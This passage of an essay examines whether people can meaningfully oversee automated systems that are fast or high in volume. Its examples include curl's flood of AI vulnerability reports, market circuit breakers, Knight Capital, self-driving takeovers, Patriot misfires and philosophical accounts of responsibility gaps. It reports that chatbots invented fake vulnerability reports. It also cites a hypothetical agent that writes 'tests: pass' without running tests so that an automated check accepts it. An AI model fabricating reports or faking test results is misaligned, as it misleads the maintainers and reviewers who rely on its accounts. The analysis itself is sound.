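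| | An employee of the platform viewed the file | Only software matched it |
|---|---|---|
| NCMEC | Can open it and assess how urgent it is | Cannot open it |
| Police | Can open it without a warrant | May need a warrant, depending on the court |

The detective in Grossman and colleagues' example gets a warrant to be safe, opens the file and finds the same meme again. By not viewing the file, the platform saved a few seconds of an employee's time but took up several hours of police time. Platforms do have a good reason for not looking, since it spares their staff from viewing abuse that someone has already identified.

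These rulings protect privacy and don't depend on whether anyone exercised judgement. The court in *Wilson* would probably accept an employee's two-second glance at a file, but not an automated match, even one that is almost never wrong. A rule meant to keep officials from searching private files could therefore encourage review in name only.

*Ackerman* also makes bad reports harder to fix. If NCMEC told platforms what to look for, a court might treat the platforms as government agents and exclude the evidence they found. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory, NCMEC therefore hesitates to put its advice in writing, and new staff at platforms have to learn from other companies. The researchers suggest that a different organisation publish the guidance. They also want the Supreme Court to settle whether a hash match is enough.

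### When the reports are right

Software can also find real problems faster than people can fix them. The best-documented example is curl, a free program for transferring data that runs in phones, cars, televisions and most online services. Seven maintainers handled its security reports in 2025, and assessing one took them anything from hours to several days, according to *From suspicion to published curl CVE* by Daniel Stenberg (2025), who founded curl and still leads its development.

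From 2019, curl paid people who found security flaws, spending a little over $100,000 on 87 confirmed flaws. Then people began sending reports that chatbots had made up. A typical one described a dangerous function that did not exist and a crash that had never happened. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, required people to declare any use of AI, but LWN, a news site about free software, reports that they stopped admitting to it after three or four submissions. He banned offenders, but they opened new accounts. He wrote on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, that he had also rejected a submission fee because it would be hard to run across borders and would deter some honest reporters. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying for reports.

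The invented reports nearly disappeared. They may have done so partly because the money had gone, but AI models were also improving quickly. Soon curl was receiving more reports than before, and this time most described something real:

| Period | Reports | Confirmed as security flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Less than half the 2025 rate | Over 15% |
| 2025 | Three or four a week by September | Under 5% |
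| Spring 2026 | About twice the 2025 rate | 15–16% |

With twice as many reports and three times the share proving real, maintainers have about six times as many real flaws to handle. A false report needs no more work once someone rejects it, but for a real one the maintainers also have to judge its severity, write a fix, find out when the flaw entered the code and publish a warning. In the slides for his talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) notes that better reports take longer to assess. In *The pressure*, written before the middle of the year, he described spending almost every working day on reports and worrying about his colleagues' health.

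Curl received even more reports by autumn, about ten a day during one stretch of October, according to Stenberg's newsletter *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. Even at four hours each, ten reports would take five people a full working day. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg reported that the maintainers of more than 25 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, had told him they were seeing the same trend. His poll was informal, and people with the problem were more likely to answer.

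Finding flaws has become far cheaper than checking them. Stenberg's slides include an example from Contrast Security, a company that sells security tools, in which an AI scan of a large business program cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost $128,000 in wages, about 400 times as much as the scan, not including the cost of any fixes.

Many people advised Stenberg to ignore AI reports. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) explains that he refused because most are accurate and leaving a known flaw in place would betray curl's users. Some of the flaws are serious. In his newsletter of November 14, 2026, Stenberg credits Anthropic with finding a recent one that the project rated high, its second most severe grade. Before 2026, curl had last published a flaw of that severity in October 2023.

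Curl's maintainers cannot fully control the flow by rejecting reports either. Each confirmed flaw gets a number in a public catalogue called CVE, and a project may assign numbers for its own software. But if curl refuses to number a real flaw, the reporter can appeal, and another body can issue the number.

The strain led curl to change its rules. Since October 26, 2026, anyone reporting a flaw of low or medium severity has had to do so in public, where outsiders can help assess it and check the fix. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, accepts that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit these flaws, and that it spreads the work on each report among more people without reducing it. Contributors may now have at most two proposed code changes open at once. The maintainers have also raised the threshold for a security flaw, so they treat more of the unlikely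 problems as ordinary bugs.

Setting a higher threshold for security warnings because the queue of reports is too long would be a bad sign, since the danger of a flaw doesn't depend on how busy the maintainers are. Stenberg also has a better reason, which is that AI tools try strange combinations of options that no real program would use. A warning about a flaw that appears only in such a combination creates work for every company that uses curl without making anyone safer.

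An automated scan by Anthropic offers a small test of whether the maintainers still judge for themselves. In November it sent curl 45 suspected security flaws in a single email. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports what the maintainers decided:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Security flaw | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

In the last case, the suggested correction would have created the weakness that the report warned about. The AI was good at noticing faults in the code but much worse at judging whether they mattered. Stenberg says people are also poor at this, and the stricter bar accounts for some of the 36. Still, the maintainers overruled the scanner on 40 of its 45 claims and lowered the severity of the only one it had rated medium. Nearly two weeks later, 11 of the problems remained unfixed.

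Software now does most of the searching, while curl's maintainers still decide what counts as a flaw. The reports have improved curl, and many include working demonstrations that make the claims easier to verify. But reviewing them leaves the maintainers less time for everything else. The number of reports may eventually fall, because old code contains a limited number of mistakes, though programmers keep adding new ones.

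### A database with too many entries

Other organisations rely on the CVE catalogue to decide what to repair first. For years the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tried to analyse every entry for its National Vulnerability Database, adding the affected products and an independent severity score. Submissions rose by 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025, according to NIST (2026). Staff analysed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45 per cent more than in any earlier year, but still fell further behind.

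In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to analyse every reported flaw. It now prioritises flaws that could do the most widespread damage, including those attackers are already exploiting. It has set aside most of the backlog from before March and no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the submitter has supplied one. By mid-November the year's total had passed 100,000 entries (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*), more than twice the number staff had analysed in their record year.

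Assessing the most dangerous flaws first makes sense, and probably leads to better judgement about them than rushing through every flaw. But the rest no longer get a second opinion, so their severity ratings in the database now often come only from the organisations that submitted them. Each company still decides for itself what to repair.

Constantin (2026) reports in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* that the security company JFrog examined 55 flaws from a single online repository and found that AI had invented 54 of them. The invented flaws still reached the US database, where one entry carried the maximum severity score of 10. Curl's maintainers would probably have rejected such reports, since they test claims against their own code. The staff of a central database find it much harder to check whether a flaw exists, because the database covers thousands of programs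 they did not write.

NIST will consider analysing a neglected entry if someone emails to ask. This lets users challenge its priorities, but only if they notice that an entry is important or false, and many of them had relied on NIST to do that. In August, NIST asked the public how to modernise the database for AI-driven research, according to *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026). Automated analysis could clear much of the queue, but if it accepted a convincing fabricated report, fewer people would be in a position to notice.

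## Can people keep control of events that are over before they can react?

Unlike the software flaws in NIST's backlog, a collapsing share price or a car drifting out of its lane can't wait until someone has time to look at it. For reaction-time mismatches like these, people have to set rules beforehand. A limit blocks certain actions, such as any single order for more than $1 million of shares. A default determines what the system does if nobody responds. A halt, such as a circuit breaker, stops the system altogether.

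### Five seconds in Chicago

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour, in what became known as the flash crash. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, investigated it together. Their staffs published their findings that September as part of the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

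The trouble began with E-mini futures, contracts whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. A mutual fund company wanted to sell 75,000 of them, worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program that aimed to sell contracts equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or how quickly the sale went. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the regulators' account at length, and most of the times below come from it.

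| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling. Fast automated traders and other buyers absorb the first contracts |
| 2:41 to 2:45:27 | The E-mini falls by more than 5 per cent |
| 2:45:28 | Offers to buy have shrunk to under 1 per cent of their level that morning. The exchange's software pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes. The price steadies and then rises |
| 2:40 to 3:00 | More than 20,000 trades in individual shares and funds take place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40 |
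| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its earlier price |

No program had to malfunction for this to happen. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fast traders behaved much as they had on the previous three days. But these firms hold very few contracts, even for a few minutes, and together with slower dealers they never held more than 6,000. They mostly sold to each other. According to the regulators, fast traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts in the 14 seconds before the pause but added only about 200 to their holdings. This trading raised the volume, which made the fund's program sell faster. The fund sold in about 20 minutes as many contracts as it had once taken more than five hours to sell.

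The pause came from a rule called Stop Logic. If the next trades would move the E-mini's price by more than six index points, roughly half a per cent, the software stops all trades for five seconds, while traders can still enter, change or cancel orders. An auction then sets a single price, and normal trading resumes.

CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credits the pause with bringing in the buyers who started the recovery. It has an interest in saying so, and prices might have turned anyway. However, the fund's program kept selling for another five minutes while prices rose, so the recovery did not depend on that selling stopping. A person can barely read a screen in five seconds, so the people who controlled the outcome were probably those who had chosen the six-point range in advance.

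The pause applied only to futures, so individual shares kept falling after 2:45. Some large companies' shares sold for a cent, and the exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades. A market-wide circuit breaker existed, but it required a 10 per cent fall, and the Dow Jones index had fallen by about 9. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an official advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after major news.

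### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares, lost more than $460 million through a software error. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how this happened, in findings that Knight neither admitted nor denied.

Knight's order router split customers' large orders into small ones and sent them to the exchanges. In late July a technician installed new code on seven of its eight servers but missed the eighth. That server still had an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on. Power Peg used to count the shares it bought and stop when an order was complete, but in 2005 Knight had moved the counter elsewhere without retesting Power Peg.

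When the market opened, 212 customer orders reached the eighth server, which sent out small orders for them without stopping. In about 45 minutes Knight made 4 million trades, roughly 1,500 a second. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

Knight's staff had some chance to prevent this. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system had sent 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody had set them up as alerts and staff didn't generally read them. Senior staff noticed the huge positions when trading opened. Their monitoring screen lagged in heavy trading and didn't display the limits, so they had to know these by heart. Technicians then tried to find the fault while the router was still running. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which switched on Power Peg there too.

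The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million. If the positions built up at an even rate, the account would have passed that limit in about a second. But Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order, although it already had an automatic shutdown for some strategies at one of its trading desks.

A 2010 SEC rule already required Knight and other brokers to block orders that were clearly wrong or would take them past a preset amount of capital. The rule also requires the chief executive to certify the controls each year, but the certificate that Knight's chief executive signed mistakenly referred only to "processes". Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first under the rule.

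Knight's staff had forty-five minutes, which was plenty of time to disconnect the faulty system from the market. They spent it diagnosing the problem, and they had no instructions on when to disconnect a system. A limit on the firm's total position would have stopped the orders without anyone having to know about Power Peg.

### Do circuit breakers calm a market?

A limit like the one Knight lacked checks each order before it reaches the exchange, whereas a circuit breaker stops everyone's trading after prices have moved. In the United States, trading in shares halts for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13 per cent. The market closes for the day if it reaches 20 per cent. The 7 and 13 per cent halts don't apply after 3:25 p.m.

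The market-wide breaker had tripped only once before March 2020, when the pandemic set it off four times in ten days. The MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) gives the times:

| Date | Trading halted | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34:13 | Down 7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35:44 | Down 9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30:01 | Down 12% |
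| March 18 | 12:56:17 | Down 5.2% |

The group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. On three of the four days the index ended lower than when trading stopped, but the halts weren't meant to prop up prices, and the pandemic gave investors good reasons to sell. Research by the WFE, the exchanges' international trade body, found that prices became more stable and selling pressure eased after trading resumed. Both conclusions come from the industry that runs the halts, and nobody can observe how those four days would have gone without them. The finance professor Hui Chen saw no obvious sign in the data that the market had stopped working as it approached the threshold for a halt, and thinks it would probably have been fine without one.

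The main concern of *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) is that a trading halt can bring on the fall it is meant to interrupt. If the index is down 6 per cent and trading halts at 7, an investor who needs to sell today has reason to sell now. Other investors reason the same way, and their selling pushes the index towards the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect. The paper derives it from a mathematical model, then looks for it in E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020. The model correctly predicted that prices would swing more widely and trading would increase near a threshold. Large falls tend to be turbulent anyway, so it is hard to tell how much of this the threshold caused.

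In January 2016 China introduced a circuit breaker that halted trading after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 per cent fall. Vereckey recounts in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that it tripped on two of its first four days and that the authorities then abolished it. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts failed to stabilise prices and only delayed their adjustment to news.

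Other studies have found the opposite of a magnet effect. Clapham (2018), in *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, examined 3,271 short interruptions on two European exchanges and found that trading slowed as prices approached the trigger. Before interruptions caused by falling prices, the price began to recover. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) reports a similar slowdown before individual Chinese shares reached their daily limits. The WFE also found that traders held back before the American halts of 2020.

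These results may differ because the halts worked differently. An investor who expects to trade again within minutes has little reason to rush. In China, the threshold for closing the market was only two percentage points beyond the first halt, so anyone still holding shares after that halt had a strong reason to sell. This explanation fits the studies, but none of them tested it directly.

A threshold can also become outdated. South Korea has an early brake called a sidecar, which suspends computerised bulk trading for five minutes when share futures move by 5 per cent for at least a minute. If the main index then falls by 8 per cent, a circuit breaker stops all trading for 20 minutes. By the end of July 2026, the exchange had used the sidecar 43 times that year on its main market, compared with 26 times in the crisis year of 2008. Lee (2026) reports in *Korea's sidecar system faces test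 as triggers hit record high* that shares often kept falling until the circuit breaker tripped. It did so for the tenth time that year on November 6, according to The Korea Herald's *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026).

Chen recommends letting prices fall further before a halt in markets where large movements are normal, and looking for direct signs that trading has broken down. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* suggests triggering halts based on volatility instead of how far prices have fallen, which reduced the magnet effect in its model.

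### Handing a car back to its driver

It takes much longer to take over a car that has been driving itself than to press a button in response to a signal. The driver has to look up, work out what the traffic is doing, find the wheel and pedals, and decide what to do. In a 2019 review of 129 studies, Bo Zhang and colleagues found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. Most of these studies used simulators, and many gave drivers a reason to hurry.

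Designers can't rely on the average time drivers need to take back control, because they have to allow for slow drivers too. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 people in a simulator to take back control at 70 miles an hour, with no emergency and no deadline. The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds, and at that speed a car covers some 800 metres in 26 seconds.

Drivers can also take back the wheel before they are ready to drive well. In a 2014 simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues, drivers needed around 40 seconds to steer steadily again. Christian Gold and colleagues gave drivers either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Those given five seconds reacted sooner but braked harder and checked their surroundings less.

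Around 2012, Google lent employees cars that could drive themselves on motorways and told them to watch the road at all times. Cameras showed one employee turning round to search the back seat for a laptop while the car was travelling at 65 miles an hour. After seeing this, Google decided to build cars that would never need the passenger to take over.

Engineers now distinguish between cars that rely on a driver as the backup and cars that can reach a safe stop by themselves. International rules from 2020 for automated lane-keeping combine the two approaches by setting a default in advance for when the driver doesn't respond. The car asks the driver to take over and waits at least ten seconds. If the driver still hasn't responded, the car slows down in its lane and stops with its hazard lights on.

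Stopping can still be the wrong response, and so can moving to a better place to stop. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, which triggered a rule to pull over, and the car dragged her about six metres towards the kerb. Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions, but the designers had not planned for a person under the car.

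### A minute to shoot or wait

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and can fire at them automatically. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. In a third incident, a Patriot radar targeted an American jet and the pilot fired at the radar, but no one was hurt.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on March 23. The Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, because it was descending towards the battery and did not answer an electronic request to identify itself. According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 inquiry report, a power failure had probably disabled the Tornado's identification equipment without warning its crew.

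The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. That was long enough to react, but they had little information they could have used to tell that the classification was wrong. Their battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they couldn't see the wider airspace. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, and the training had covered general threats more than false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as it changed course.

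The inquiry also criticised the classification criteria as too broad, because they were based on missiles from around the world instead of those Iraq was likely to have.

On April 2, Patriots shot down an American F/A-18 after operators mistook it for a ballistic missile. In a 2005 summary of the Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that crews had used a largely automatic procedure designed for heavy missile attacks. But Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, or more than 4,500 for each missile. With about 60 Patriot batteries watching all those flights, even a tiny error rate was likely to get someone killed, for the same reason that security teams' queues fill with false alerts. The board recommended giving operators more control.

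More control would help only if the operators also had better information and permission to wait. Waiting is risky, because an anti-radiation missile would have hit the battery and perhaps killed its crew. But that risk depends on how many such missiles the enemy has, which commanders can consider before the war and every day during it.

### What does a preset rule preserve?

A preset rule leaves people with the right to decide. The people who chose 7 per cent for the American circuit breaker had time to consult others and study past crashes, and the figure can still be changed. Critics can also read the rule and challenge it before it does any harm, which they could not do with a trader's split-second instinct. The people who set the rule can answer for it, though it is harder to say how far they are responsible in a case they could not have foreseen.

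When an automatic rule operates, nobody judges the individual case. The people who chose the threshold judged a whole class of cases, and the rule treats every case in that class alike. The Korea Times' *KRX activates buy-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp rise* (2026) reports that on October 28, 2026, a Korean chipmaker's record results helped push share futures up by 5 per cent, and the exchange suspended computerised trading, as its rule required. A person would have seen at once that this was good news.

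Rules that limit what a system can do cope with surprises better than rules that depend on classifying the situation correctly. A cap on Knight's total position would have worked whether the cause was old code, a typing error or a thief, because it limits the damage without anyone having to predict the cause. The Patriot's rule was more fragile because it depended on correctly identifying what was in the sky. People setting rules for fast systems should therefore limit how much, how far or how quickly the system can act wherever possible, and rely on classification only when necessary.

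People also need to revise rules after near misses. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks traded on leftover test data. It fixed that fault but did not consider whether its other systems could send bad orders.

### When is it safe to stop?

A halt is safest when the stopped system does little harm. A closed stock market is a nuisance, and a few people may lose money because they can't sell, but most can wait 15 minutes. Elsewhere, stopping suddenly can be dangerous:

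| System | Result of a sudden stop | Safer arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Car on a motorway | A stationary obstacle in fast traffic | Slow down and leave the lane if possible |
| Nuclear reactor | The chain reaction ends, but the fuel stays hot | Stop the reaction and keep cooling the fuel |
| Aircraft autopilot | Pilots must suddenly fly by hand | Keep simpler automatic controls working |
| Missile defence | An incoming missile may hit its target | Limit in advance what the system may fire at |

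The reactors running at Fukushima in Japan stopped automatically, as designed, when an earthquake struck in March 2011. Less than an hour later a tsunami knocked out the power for their cooling systems, and three of them melted down. In 2009 the autopilot of an Air France airliner switched off over the Atlantic because ice had blocked the speed sensors, leaving the pilots to react in the little time available. They were startled and lost control, and the plane hit the sea less than five minutes later with 228 people on board.

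The halt also has to cover everything that can continue the damage, which the five-second pause in Chicago did not. After the halts of 2020, the futures exchange raised its overnight limit from 5 to 7 per cent to match the stock market's first threshold. It also arranged to reopen five minutes before the stock market, so that traders would have some idea of prices when share trading resumed.

The trigger for an automatic halt should not depend on the system that may be failing. Knight's monitoring screen fell behind because of the trades it was supposed to show, so a halt that relied on it might have come late. False alarms should also do little harm, because people will cause some of them on purpose. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco found they could immobilise a driverless car by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet. The passengers were safe, but a stalled car can block a fire engine.

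Restarting needs as much planning as stopping. When American exchanges prepared to rehearse a full-day closure in 2019, they found they had different plans for reopening the next morning. They had agreed on a common procedure by March 2020, when the circuit breaker tripped four times. The order for Knight, by contrast, describes staff experimenting on live servers because nobody had planned what to do first.

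## Who is responsible when the person who signed could not have checked?

Knight Capital's chief executive had signed the yearly certificate on the firm's risk controls before the controls failed. Such a signature records who had authority over a decision, but not whether that person knew enough to make it.

### Knowledge and control

Philosophers usually hold people responsible for a harm only if they knew enough about what they were doing and had enough control over it. Matthias explains in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that a person must know the particular facts surrounding an action and be able to choose freely among suitable alternatives. Kiener (2025) calls these the epistemic condition and the control condition.

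Speed mainly weakens people's control over a system. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm, nobody would blame the technician, because he could not have stopped it in time.

A high caseload mainly reduces what a reviewer knows about each case. Someone reviewing 400 cases an hour can still reject any of them, but doesn't know which ones to reject. Rejecting them all would instead harm the people whose cases should have been approved.

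Someone who signs without checking still knows that they haven't checked. A building inspector who certifies a staircase without visiting it can't know that the wood is rotten, but can still be at fault for signing. How much the inspector is to blame depends on what else they could have done. A senior inspector who could have refused deserves more blame than a trainee whose manager threatened to dismiss anyone who fell behind.

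### Machines that learn their own rules

A responsibility gap occurs when no one meets the conditions for being held responsible for a harm. Matthias traces such gaps to machines that learn. He argues that an ordinary machine's manual transfers control from the maker to the user, because it describes what the machine will do. If a candle burns down a house in normal use, the user is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the maker is.

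A learning machine upsets this arrangement because its behaviour depends partly on what happens after it leaves the factory. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that adapts to a building's traffic leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so the executive misses an important meeting. The maker could not have predicted this, and nobody in the building told the lift to do it. Matthias thinks society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or find a new way of dealing with the harm they cause.

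He also considers adding a human checker to a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. He argues that if an expert were available to check every diagnosis, nobody would need the program. But the program would still be useful if an expert elsewhere checked only some of the results. Its designers had made it very unlikely to miss a cancer but more likely to raise a false alarm, so checking only the positive results would catch most of its mistakes.

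Matthias's argument works better against blaming someone for one unpredictable act than against blaming a company for using a machine it knows will sometimes go wrong. He replies that a statistic about how most lifts perform cannot rule out an error by any one lift. But drug makers know how often a medicine causes serious side effects without knowing which patients will suffer them, and people still expect the makers to answer for selling it. Matthias accepts that a lift maker could be responsible for failing to warn buyers of the danger.

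### Blaming the nearest person

People may also put too much blame for a harm on the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses its title term for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the operator's expense.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the operators had no instrument that showed the water level directly. They had to infer it from a misleading reading, concluded there was too much water, and switched off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed human error. The operators made the accident worse, but they relied on a control room that other people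 had designed.

Official rules can direct blame the same way. American regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for an aircraft and treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Elish argues that under these rules, the pilots are the only part of the system that can have failed in a crash like the Air France one, where the autopilot switched off as designed.

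Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. Technicians had triggered the fault by typing commands quickly, but the press blamed the computer. Investigators had spent months on the accidents and traced the fault to the manufacturer before the public heard about them. Elish therefore expects crumple zones mainly after sudden, well-publicised accidents, when people want an explanation before anyone has investigated.

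In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. An employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. Chiodo and colleagues give the timing:

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | The employee is looking down |
| 5.6 | The car's system detects the pedestrian but misclassifies her |
| 1.5 | The system first predicts a collision |
| 0.2 | The system warns the employee |
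| 0.02 | The employee takes the wheel |

The warning gave the employee about as much time as a person needs to press a button in a laboratory test. Uber's software had also disabled the car's original automatic braking, which would probably have stopped the car in time. Prosecutors charged the employee but not the company, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation. She was partly to blame, since police concluded that she had probably been streaming a television programme, and an attentive driver might have braked without waiting for a warning. But hers was one of several failures, and no other led to a criminal conviction.

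Chiodo and colleagues identify a reason why this may happen often. When a person works with an AI throughout a task, each influences the other, so it becomes hard to tell which of them caused a mistake. The role of someone who only approves the final answer is easy to identify, so the person who contributed least may be the easiest to blame.

Elish's idea describes who gets blamed, but she does not offer it as an explanation of why nobody had proper control.

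### Control from a distance

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to define the kind of control that would keep people responsible. Writing mainly about autonomous weapons, they argued that having a person in the loop isn't enough. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on affects what happens but may have no idea whether it is right. They proposed two conditions for what they call meaningful human control.

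The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts those reasons depend on. An image program that separates wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background fails this condition. It may score well on a test, but it will label a husky photographed in snow as a wolf.

The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose programmers know a weapon's weaknesses but assume the commander will be responsible for using it, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that this leaves a responsibility gap, even though everyone meant well.

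Under this account, people can control an event that ends before they can react. An airbag can meet both conditions because its engineers understood the crash they were designing for and knew that people would hold them responsible if it failed. But someone who approves thousands of cases without reading them may provide no human control over the system.

The tracking condition leaves open whose reasons should count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control of it. Their conditions are meant to show whether someone is responsible for what a system does, and a system that meets them can still do wrong.

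### Authority without understanding

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, are more directly concerned with volume. They consider software companies where AI agents write code, automated tests check it and a person approves each change. They define a responsibility vacuum for a decision D as follows:

ResponsibilityVacuum(D) ⇔ Occurred(D) ∧ ∀E: ¬(Authority(E, D) ∧ Capacity(E, D))

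A decision has been made, but no person or body had both authority over it and the capacity to understand it. Authority is the formal right to trigger the decision, whether or not the person understands it. Capacity is the ability to work out, in the time available, what went into the decision, how the system reached it and how it could be wrong. This takes time, attention and access to the underlying evidence, so even an expert with authority can lack capacity.

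Let G be the rate at which decisions arrive and H the rate at which a person can properly verify them. The limit G ≤ H is much the same as V × L ≤ C, but Romanchuk and Bondar add a threshold, τ. They argue that once G > τH, the reviewer has too little time to understand any change, so approval no longer depends on understanding. They describe this as a sudden shift to a different kind of review rather than a gradual loss of quality.

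Romanchuk and Bondar assume that this threshold exists but do not estimate it. They say their argument doesn't depend on its value. That is true of the general point that a person can be given too much to review, but experiments would have to show whether the shift is sudden. The American patent examiners did worse work with less time, but they did not stop examining. An overloaded reviewer could also read some cases properly and approve the rest unread, and the vacuum would then cover only the unread ones.

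Their most interesting claim is that adding automated checks can make human review worse. A company that has released faulty code will often add more tests. Each test gives the reviewer another green tick, which is much quicker to read than the code. If the reviewer has no extra time, the ticks take attention away from the code. Eventually reviewers may come to depend on the ticks and rarely open the code. This lowers H, so the company reaches nominal review sooner.

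It then becomes hard to find anyone who can answer for a mistake. The reviewer relied on the tests, and the tests may have relied on what an agent reported. In one of Romanchuk and Bondar's examples, a program looks for the words "tests: pass" in an agent's output and treats them as proof that the tests succeeded, even though the agent could have written those words without running any tests.

Romanchuk and Bondar invented the examples to illustrate their argument and did not study a particular company. Their claim about extra checks is plausible, but they provide no measurements. A company could test it by recording, as it adds checks, how often reviewers open the changed code and whether they still find planted errors.

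Even if the claim is correct, the extra checks may be worth having. In Anthropic's study, an automated check blocked far more dangerous commands than the human testers did. A company could therefore have fewer accidents but have nobody who understood the decisions behind those that still happened.

### Is there a gap at all?

Even when there is a responsibility vacuum over one decision, someone can be clearly responsible for the conditions that produced it. A manager who tells staff to approve 400 cases an hour controls that target and needs no special expertise to see that nobody will read the files. The manager may know nothing about any particular case, but is still responsible for making careful review impossible.

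Several philosophers deny that technology creates a responsibility gap, for different reasons. Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues that moral responsibility is a flexible process that can adapt to new kinds of technology. Kiener thinks AI produces an abundance of responsibility, because many people are responsible for the harm it causes. Johannes Himmelreich argues that people can have the relevant kind of control over what an autonomous system does. Sebastian Köhler suggests that a looser relationship, such as supervising the system, may be enough for responsibility.

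Himmelreich and Köhler argue that the dispute is partly about what "responsibility" means. They recommend choosing a meaning according to what people need the concept to do. If its main purpose is to give people what they deserve, it seems unfair to blame a manager for an error that nobody could have predicted. If its purpose is to encourage people to prevent harm, holding the manager responsible makes more sense, because the manager can hire staff or slow the work down. This explains why people who agree about the facts of a case can disagree about whether it contains a responsibility gap, though it doesn't show that there are no gaps.

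When several people may be responsible, the designer can blame the staffing, the manager can blame the software and the reviewer can blame both. Chiodo and colleagues suggest that courts could learn from British asbestos cases in which several employers had exposed a worker to asbestos and nobody could tell whose fibres had caused the worker's mesothelioma, a type of cancer. In 2006 the House of Lords made each employer liable in proportion to the exposure it had caused. Parliament soon went further and let mesothelioma victims recover the full amount from any one of the employers.

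This approach can ensure that victims receive compensation without first settling who caused what. It is less useful for criminal punishment, which usually requires proof of what a particular person did and knew.

### Cigna: 1.2 seconds a claim

In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, a large American health insurer, were rejecting claims without opening patients' files. Cigna's software compared each test or procedure with a list of the diagnoses for which the company would pay. It sent mismatches to a company doctor, who could reject them in batches. According to internal records obtained by ProPublica, doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

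At that speed, 300,000 claims take 100 hours. At ten minutes each, they would take 50,000 hours, which is the full-time work of more than 150 doctors for two months. Some claims could have received a careful review that took longer than the average, but not many, because 100 hours is only enough for 600 ten-minute reviews.

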